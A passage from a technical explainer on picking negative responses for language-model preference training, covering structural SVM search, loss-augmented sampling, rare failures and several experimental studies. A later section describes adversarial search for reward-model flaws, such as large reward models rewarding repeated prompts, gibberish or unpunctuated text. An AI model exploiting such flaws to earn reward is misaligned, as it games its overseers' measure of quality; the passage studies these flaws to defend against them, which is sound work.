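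$$g_w\cdot g_l > \Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{w}\Big)\lVert g_w\rVert^2.$$

At a margin of 2 with $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor in parentheses is 1.84 without an offset and 1.10 with an offset of 5. Raising the offset may therefore require a stronger likelihood term.

The final margin alone doesn't reliably show whether the preferred response has become less likely. In Mouiche and Bahi's comparison, DPO after extra supervised training and Gate-DPO ended with almost the same margin, but the score for preferred responses fell by 12.2 with the first method and rose by 1.2 with the second.

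Offsets based on task loss are difficult to use when a serious error changes very little of the text. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" are nearly identical, so their gradients are likely to be strongly entangled, but the error is grave and calls for a large offset. Filtering by similarity could discard this pair, although it is one of the most important to learn. Yuan and colleagues propose a loss that contrasts only the important tokens, here the two doses. This would remove the shared words from the comparison, so the large offset would apply only to the doses.

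## Which wrong responses does training need to see?

Training with the structured hinge loss finds its negatives by searching all outputs for the one that most violates a margin condition. An exact search is infeasible for a language model, so preference training has to get its negative responses another way. Research on structured prediction has results on the harm an imperfect search does, and several experiments with language models have compared ways of choosing negatives.

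### Searching for the worst violation

A structural support vector machine has one margin condition for each wrong output of each training example, far too many to list. Joachims and colleagues train it with a cutting-plane algorithm, which builds up a short list of conditions called the working set:

1. Start with an empty working set and all weights at zero.
2. For each training example, use loss-augmented inference to find the output with the largest sum of task loss and score.
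3. If that output's shortfall exceeds the shortfall already allowed for the example by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, add its condition to the working set and retrain on the whole set.
4. Stop when a full pass over the examples adds nothing.

In the four-response example, A is correct, and B (a clumsy phrase), C (a factual error) and D (nonsense) have task losses of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0. Suppose that training can set the four scores independently, minimizes the sum of their squares and allows no shortfalls. All scores start at zero, so D has the worst violation, 1.0. Retraining on D's condition alone gives A a score of 0.5 and D a score of −0.5. A now leads B and C by 0.5, which is enough for B but 0.1 too little for C. This shortfall exceeds the tolerance of 0.05, so C's condition joins the working set. The next retraining gives A 0.53, C −0.07 and D −0.47. All three conditions now hold,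 so the algorithm stops without training on B.

Working sets stay small on real data too. In *Cutting-Plane Training of Structural SVMs*, Joachims, Finley and Yu combine each example's worst violation into a single condition per round. The limit on the number of rounds then depends on the tolerance and the penalty for shortfalls, but not on the number of training examples. They usually needed fewer than a few hundred conditions, even with hundreds of thousands of examples, so a few well-chosen negatives can replace an astronomical number of them.

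The guarantee comes from the stopping rule. In the last pass, the search considered every output of every example and found none whose shortfall exceeded the allowed amount by more than $\varepsilon$. If random sampling replaces the search, the same rule covers only the outputs drawn, so an output that was never drawn may violate its condition by any amount.

### When the search misses outputs

Finley and Joachims (2008), in *Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable*, worked out which guarantees still hold when the search is approximate. An undergenerating search considers only some of the outputs. For example, greedy search changes one label at a time for as long as the total improves. An overgenerating search considers all the real outputs and some impossible ones, such as a labeling in which a label is half on and half off. This larger set can be easier to search exactly.

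| Guarantee | Exact search | Undergenerating | Overgenerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stops after a limited number of conditions | yes | yes | yes |
| Every condition holds to within the tolerance | yes | no | yes |
| The training loss bounds the task loss on the training data | yes | only with an extra term | yes, if prediction uses the same search |
| Training reaches the lowest value of the original objective | yes | no | not always |

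Sampling from a language model is undergenerating, because it produces real responses but may miss the worst one. The extra term in the table applies only if the search always finds an output whose total is at least a fraction $\rho$ of the highest possible total. If $\rho$ is 0.9 and the correct output has a score of 10, the term is $(1-0.9)\times 10 = 1$, which is as large as the full range of a task loss between 0 and 1. Random sampling does not guarantee any such fraction. The definition also fails for negative scores such as log-probabilities, where even the best output does not meet it.

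Finley and Joachims found that models trained with overgenerating searches were more robust on six datasets in which an input can have several labels. For text, such a search would need a larger set that contains every possible response and is still easier to search. Such a set is hard to construct when each token's probability depends on everything before it.

An incomplete search can make training look finished when it is not. *Learning a Loopy Model For Semantic Segmentation Exactly* (2013) trained a model to label image regions with 21 classes. With a fast undergenerating search, training stopped when the search found no more violations, and the training objective appeared to be 67.62. An exact search then found violations that the fast one had missed, and showed that the true value was 69.92. Training with exact search reached 67.66. The missed violations did not visibly reduce accuracy,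 since the model trained with the fast search labeled 84.6 percent correctly and the one trained with exact search 84.3 percent. Exact training took about 30 minutes, compared with 4 for the fast search alone. It first reused stored violations, then ran the fast search, and used the slow exact search only when neither found a violation.

The damage may not show up in accuracy, however. In *Reified Context Models*, Steinhardt and Liang (2015) trained models to read handwritten words. One used beam search, keeping only the ten most promising partial outputs at a time, and read 87.1 percent of the words correctly. Another also represented the remaining outputs, in coarse groups, and read 88.5 percent. The models differed much more in how reliable their confidence was. If each answers its most confident cases first and stops when its accuracy falls below 99 percent, the beam search model can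 answer 16 percent of the words and the other model 82 percent. With a beam of 200, which makes the search almost exact, the beam search model can answer 86 percent. Steinhardt and Liang attribute the overconfidence to the alternatives that beam search leaves out. A language model trained against a narrow set of negatives may have a similar weakness that is not visible in its average accuracy.

One response to imperfect search is to train the model for the search it will actually use. *Learning as Search Optimization* (Daumé and Marcu, 2005) runs the search during training and updates the weights whenever no correct partial output remains in the queue. It then restarts the search from the correct partial outputs. Daumé and Marcu argue that it is useless to learn about cases the model will never encounter. For a language model, this is an argument for using on-policy negatives, sampled from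 the model during training, instead of offline negatives from a fixed dataset. But training changes which cases the model encounters, so on-policy negatives have to be resampled as the model changes.

### Comparing the model's answer with a slightly worse one

The cutting-plane algorithm compares the worst violation with the correct output. McAllester, Hazan and Keshet (2010), in *Direct Loss Minimization for Structured Prediction*, compare it with the model's own answer $\hat y$ instead. They assume a linear score $s(x,y') = w\cdot\phi(x,y')$, where $\phi$ is a vector of features, and prove that

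$$\nabla_w\, \mathbb E\big[L(\hat y,y)\big] = \lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac1\epsilon\,\mathbb E\big[\phi(x,y_\epsilon)-\phi(x,\hat y)\big], \qquad y_\epsilon=\arg\max_{y'}\big[s(x,y')+\epsilon L(y',y)\big].$$

The left side is the gradient of the expected task loss, not of a surrogate. This gradient exists because averaging over continuously varying inputs smooths out the jumps in the task loss.

When $\epsilon$ is small, $y_\epsilon$ differs from $\hat y$ only if another output nearly ties with the top one. A small change in the weights can change the answer only in these cases. In the four-response example, with the original scores of 2.0, 1.9, 1.7 and 0.5, C replaces A only when $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.5. Below that value, the model's answer is right and not close to changing, so the example causes no update, whereas the structured hinge loss would keep lowering C's score.

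A variant subtracts $\epsilon L$ in the search to find a slightly better output, then moves the model towards that output. McAllester and colleagues used it to align speech recordings with their phonemes. It placed 86.0 percent of the boundaries within 10 milliseconds of the correct position, compared with 80.0 percent for an earlier system based on a structural support vector machine.

The theorem does not cover text prompts, because they are discrete, although closely related updates had already become popular in machine translation. The method still suggests a reason to take both responses of a preference pair from the model's own outputs. Training then compares two responses that the model actually produces, whereas a reference answer may be one that it cannot produce.

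### Drawing negatives by score and cost

Loss-augmented inference requires finding the single worst output. The softmax-margin loss is a smooth alternative that needs only samples. This suits language models, which are easy to sample from but hard to search. *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (Vembu, 2009) similarly replaced the usual assumptions about efficient search with one about efficient sampling, for structures such as permutations and cycles.

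The softmax-margin loss can be written as

$$\log\sum_{y'}e^{\,s(x,y')+L(y',y)} - s(x,y).$$

Differentiating the logarithm gives each output a weight equal to its share of the sum:

$$\sum_{y'}q(y')\,\nabla s(x,y') - \nabla s(x,y), \qquad q(y')=\frac{e^{\,s(x,y')+L(y',y)}}{\sum_{z}e^{\,s(x,z)+L(z,y)}}.$$

The weights $q$ are positive and sum to one, so the first term is an average over outputs drawn from $q$. Training can therefore draw one response from $q$, lower its score and raise the correct response's score by the same step. On average, this procedure, called loss-augmented sampling, follows the exact gradient over all outputs.

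If the scores are log-probabilities up to a constant, $q$ is the model's distribution with each probability multiplied by $e^{L}$ and the results rescaled to sum to one.

| Response | Task loss | Model's probability | Multiplier $e^{L}$ | Probability under $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.26 | 1.82 | 0.34 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.08 | 2.72 | 0.15 |

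The factual error is now the most common draw. Nonsense comes up twice as often as before but is still the rarest. When A is drawn, the two terms cancel, so nothing changes.

The derivation requires a step of the same size for every draw. Applying ODPO's loss to responses drawn from $q$ instead, with the task loss as the offset, would count the task loss twice and raise C's share of the push on wrong responses from 46 to 52 percent.

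Simpler rules for choosing a negative would pick B, the highest-scoring wrong response, or D, the lowest-quality one, but both already meet their margin conditions. Loss-augmented inference picks C, the only response that falls short of its margin. This choice depends on the scale of the task loss, as does the effect of an offset.

### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 responses. Suppose also that this answer has a task loss of 5, while every other response has a task loss close to zero. If a million people send that prompt, about 100 of them get the dangerous answer. But 16 samples from the model have only a 0.16 percent chance of including it.

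An exact search could still flag this answer. If the correct response has a probability of 1 percent, it is 100 times as likely as the dangerous one, so it leads by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. The required margin is 5, so the lead is 0.4 too small.

Loss-augmented sampling multiplies the dangerous answer's weight by $e^5\approx148$. Its probability rises to about 1.5 percent, and 16 true samples from $q$ would include it 21 percent of the time. True samples are hard to get because the task loss of a response is known only once the response is complete. Rejection sampling, a standard method, draws from the model and keeps each response with probability $e^{L-5}$. It always keeps the dangerous answer and keeps only 0.7 percent of the harmless ones. Collecting 16 negatives this way takes about 2,340 draws. The same number of ordinary draws would also include the dangerous answer 21 percent of the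 time, so rejection sampling discards most of the harmless responses but finds the failure no faster.

Reweighting the 16 samples already drawn does not help either. Most batches do not contain the dangerous answer, so reweighting cannot give it any weight. In the rare batch that contains it once, it gets 91 percent of the total weight. Its average share over many batches is 0.15 percent instead of the 1.5 percent it should have under $q$, so the training signal is very noisy and about ten times too weak.

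Seeing the dangerous answer with 95 percent probability would take about 30,000 draws for that prompt alone. If the same kind of failure can follow many prompts, drawing 16 samples for each of 10,000 prompts would produce about 16 such answers, and the model might generalize from them. When a failure is specific to one prompt, finding it in fewer draws requires a sampler that makes it more likely.

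### Negatives from the model and from elsewhere

*Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared offline and on-policy training on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Its method, OSP, samples several responses to each prompt, ranks them and pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. Four responses ranked A, B, C and D give the pairs A–D and B–C. The differences within pairs therefore range from clear to subtle, without OSP having to compare every response with every other. OSP uses the model from before preference training to estimate how strongly one response is preferred to the other, and training targets that strength instead of only which response is better.

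| Method | Source of the responses | Helpfulness score | Summarization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | dataset | 0.919 | 1.93 |
| DPO | dataset | 0.896 | 2.24 |
| IPO | dataset | 0.925 | 2.44 |
| RLHF | the model itself | 0.932 | 2.78 |
| OSP | the model itself | 0.958 | 2.97 |

Both methods that trained on the model's own samples scored higher than both offline methods. But RLHF also uses a separate reward model, and OSP also has a different loss and graded labels, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from the source of the responses.

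Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, needed no preference labels. They treated a dataset's reference answer as the preferred response and generated up to 11 negatives for it. Their loss applies a softmax to the implicit rewards of all these responses, so it resembles the softmax-margin loss with a handful of outputs and no task loss. They tried four sources of negatives:

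- the model's own answers to the same prompt
- answers to other prompts in the same batch
- the reference answer with 15 percent of its tokens resampled from the model
- the reference answer cut off at a random point

They trained OpenLlama-3B, a small open model, on 7,505 instructions. GPT-3.5 then compared its answers to 1,000 new instructions with the reference answers.

| Training | Steps | Win rate against the reference (%) |
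|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 200 | 50.5 |
| Own answers as negatives | 200 | 56.0 |
| Own answers, ranked | 200 | 64.3 |
| Next-token prediction | 1,000 | 52.2 |
| Mixture of the other three kinds | 1,000 | 57.6 |
| The same mixture, ranked | 1,000 | 60.8 |
| DPO with one unhelpful answer by GPT-3.5 | 1,000 | 55.5 |

The ranked versions also order the negatives by how similar in meaning they are to the reference answer. Ranking the model's own answers added 8 points, more than the 5.5 points gained by using them as negatives in the first place. Ranking gives the loss a rough version of the task loss, since a close miss no longer counts the same as an irrelevant text. The model's own answers, when ranked, beat the ranked mixture with a fifth of the training steps, although the different training lengths make this comparison loose. With the older GPT2-XL, the order was the same but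 the gap was smaller, at 50.6 against 47.6 percent.

Very easy negatives can even do harm. In a second task, the model had to continue Wikipedia text from the first 15 percent of a passage. Training with continuations of other passages as negatives lowered the win rate from 50.8 to 45.5 percent. Averaging the resulting weights with those of the ordinary model, which counted for more in the average, raised it to 53.8 percent. Telling the right continuation from one on another subject requires little more than recognizing the topic, so these negatives do little to train the model to write better continuations.

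### How bad should the rejected response be?

A common recipe is to sample five responses per prompt, score them with a reward model and train with DPO on the best and the worst. Drawing more samples should give a better preferred response and a more clearly bad negative. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this improves the trained model, using four models and prompts from UltraFeedback. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 23.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2 before DPO. Training on best-against-worst pairs raised it to 45.2 percent with 5 samples per prompt and 46.9 with 20, but only to 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400.

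To find the cause, they chose responses at fixed points in each prompt's distribution of rewards. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings, with 200 samples per prompt, and repeated some with 400. The next table gives the results with 400 samples where the preferred response was the one with the highest reward.

| Reward of the rejected response | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
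|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0 |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 |
| 1 below | 48.3 |
| At the mean | 48.2 |
| 1 above | 42.3 |
| 2 above | 28.4 |

A rejected response can be too hard as well as too easy. In the results of Xiao, Ye and colleagues, both extremes are clearly worse than the three middle rows, and rejected responses almost as good as the preferred one did worst. The middle rows differ by less than a point, which is within the benchmark's usual sampling error, so the results support a looser rule than the researchers' conclusion that a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean is crucial.

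The four-response example suggests why the worst of many samples is a poor choice. If the model draws five responses, the worst is C in 54 percent of cases and D in 33 percent. With 60 draws, the worst is D more than 99 percent of the time. A larger sample therefore replaces the factual error, which the model still needs to learn about, with nonsense that it already ranks far below the correct answer.

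Their own explanation is that large differences in reward saturate DPO's loss. Their derivation puts the reward model's scores into the sigmoid, but DPO uses the implicit rewards, which are zero for every pair at the start. Extreme pairs can saturate the loss only later, if the model learns to separate them quickly. The training curves fit this later saturation, since best-against-worst pairs had the lowest training loss of the six recorded pairings.

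Xiao, Ye and colleagues recommend using the best of all the samples as the preferred response and the worst of five as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the mean. For normally distributed rewards, it is only about 1.2 standard deviations below on average, and reaching 2 would take nearly 30 draws. The difference hardly matters if the whole middle range works equally well. With this method, performance mostly rose as the total number of samples increased from 5 to 200.

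Both Hopkins and May's filter for translations and the best-against-worst rule favor pairs with the largest difference in quality. The results here suggest that this works with a small pool of candidates but stops working when the pool is large enough to contain extreme failures. A reward model's quality rating also differs from the trained model's own score, so neither rule directly selects responses that are both bad and likely.

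### Training a model to find failures

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for such responses on purpose. Their method, Adv-RM, targets a reward model $R_1$ and uses a second reward model $R_2$ as the judge. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write responses that maximize

$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y), \qquad \text{subject to } R_1(x,y) > T(x),$$

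where $T(x)$ is the average reward that $R_1$ gives to ordinary responses. This is close to loss-augmented inference. The first term is the score of the model under attack, and a low $R_2$ stands in for a high task loss. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12, which put most of the emphasis on the judge. The threshold prevents the search from returning text that $R_1$ already rejects. With $\lambda = 10$, the four-response example would yield D without a threshold but C with a threshold of 1.5.

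In a test where a third, larger reward model defined true quality, this search succeeded if it found a response that $R_1$ scored above average but whose true quality was in roughly the lowest 2.5 percent. It succeeded in 93 percent of cases with the threshold and in none without it. With equal weights on the two reward models, it succeeded in 16 percent of cases, because the two often disagreed about responses that were not bad. A simpler way to provoke errors, training a model against $R_1$ for three times the useful number of steps, succeeded in 3 percent of cases.

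Large reward models had a similar weakness. One with 27 billion parameters gave high rewards to responses that merely repeated the prompt. Another, with 70 billion, rewarded gibberish in the middle of a long text, and one with 340 billion rewarded text without punctuation. Ordinary samples rarely contain such responses, but reinforcement learning can make them common if they earn a high reward.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as negatives, each paired with an ordinary response of above-average reward, and retrained the reward model from scratch. They repeated the search on the new model and stopped after two rounds, when the search no longer succeeded. This loop has the same steps as the cutting-plane algorithm, but its stopping rule is weaker because it shows only that one search method found no more failures.

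Language models trained with the resulting reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary ones. Another method, which adds negatives drawn at random from responses to other prompts, was a strong competitor but led to less stable training. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose only from 83.3 to 84.0 percent. The share of correctly ranked pairs is a poor measure of rare failures, since the test contains few of them. The procedure took about three times as much computing time as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 of the new negatives made results worse, perhaps because the negatives were too similar to each other.

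The method suits reward models better than it suits DPO. Lowering a bizarre response's score in a reward model doesn't change the probability of any response, but lowering the probability of such an unlikely response in DPO can cause the squeezing effect.

### When the judge is wrong

A search for responses that score highly but are judged bad also finds good responses that the judge has misjudged. These mistakes make up a larger share of the results as bad responses become rarer. Suppose the judge rejects 90 percent of bad responses and 1 percent of good ones. If 2 percent of responses are bad, 35 percent of those it rejects are good. If training reduces the bad responses to 0.2 percent and the judge's error rates stay the same, 85 percent of those it rejects are good, so most of the new negatives are mislabeled.

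These wrong labels have a strong effect on training because the search selects responses that the model scores above the preferred one. The margin is then negative, so the logistic loss gives the pair more than half the maximum weight. A large offset based on the same mistaken judgment would increase the weight further.

A second judge helps if its errors are independent of the first's. In the case with 0.2 percent bad responses, requiring two such judges to agree would lower the share of wrong labels from 85 to 6 percent, while still catching 81 percent of the bad responses. But reward models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues also acknowledge that their search will miss a bad response if both of their reward models overrate it.

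They measured how well disagreement between two reward models indicates low quality. For ordinary responses, the correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.05, so disagreement is useless as a label there. For responses from the adversarial search, it was −0.70. They therefore keep only responses whose disagreement is far outside the normal range.

People judged the responses found this way to be worse than ordinary ones in 100 percent of cases for the 27-billion-parameter reward model, 83 percent for the 70-billion one and 79 percent for the 340-billion one. Each figure comes from only about 50 pairs, and the remaining cases include ties as well as wrong labels. Language models were less reliable judges. For the 70-billion-parameter reward model, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71 percent of the failures and Llama 405B only 24 percent, so filtering the negatives with Llama 405B would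 have discarded most of the real failures.

Negatives can also be mislabeled when no judge is involved. Feng and colleagues counted every answer by the model as worse than the reference answer. Yet on new prompts, GPT-3.5 preferred the ordinarily trained model's answers to the references about half the time. By that standard, many of the negatives were better than the references. Training still improved the model, which suggests that the loss can work despite many such errors when the negatives are ordinary samples. Errors matter more in a set of 1,000 deliberately sought failures, because each pair carries a large weight, but people can check a set that small by hand.
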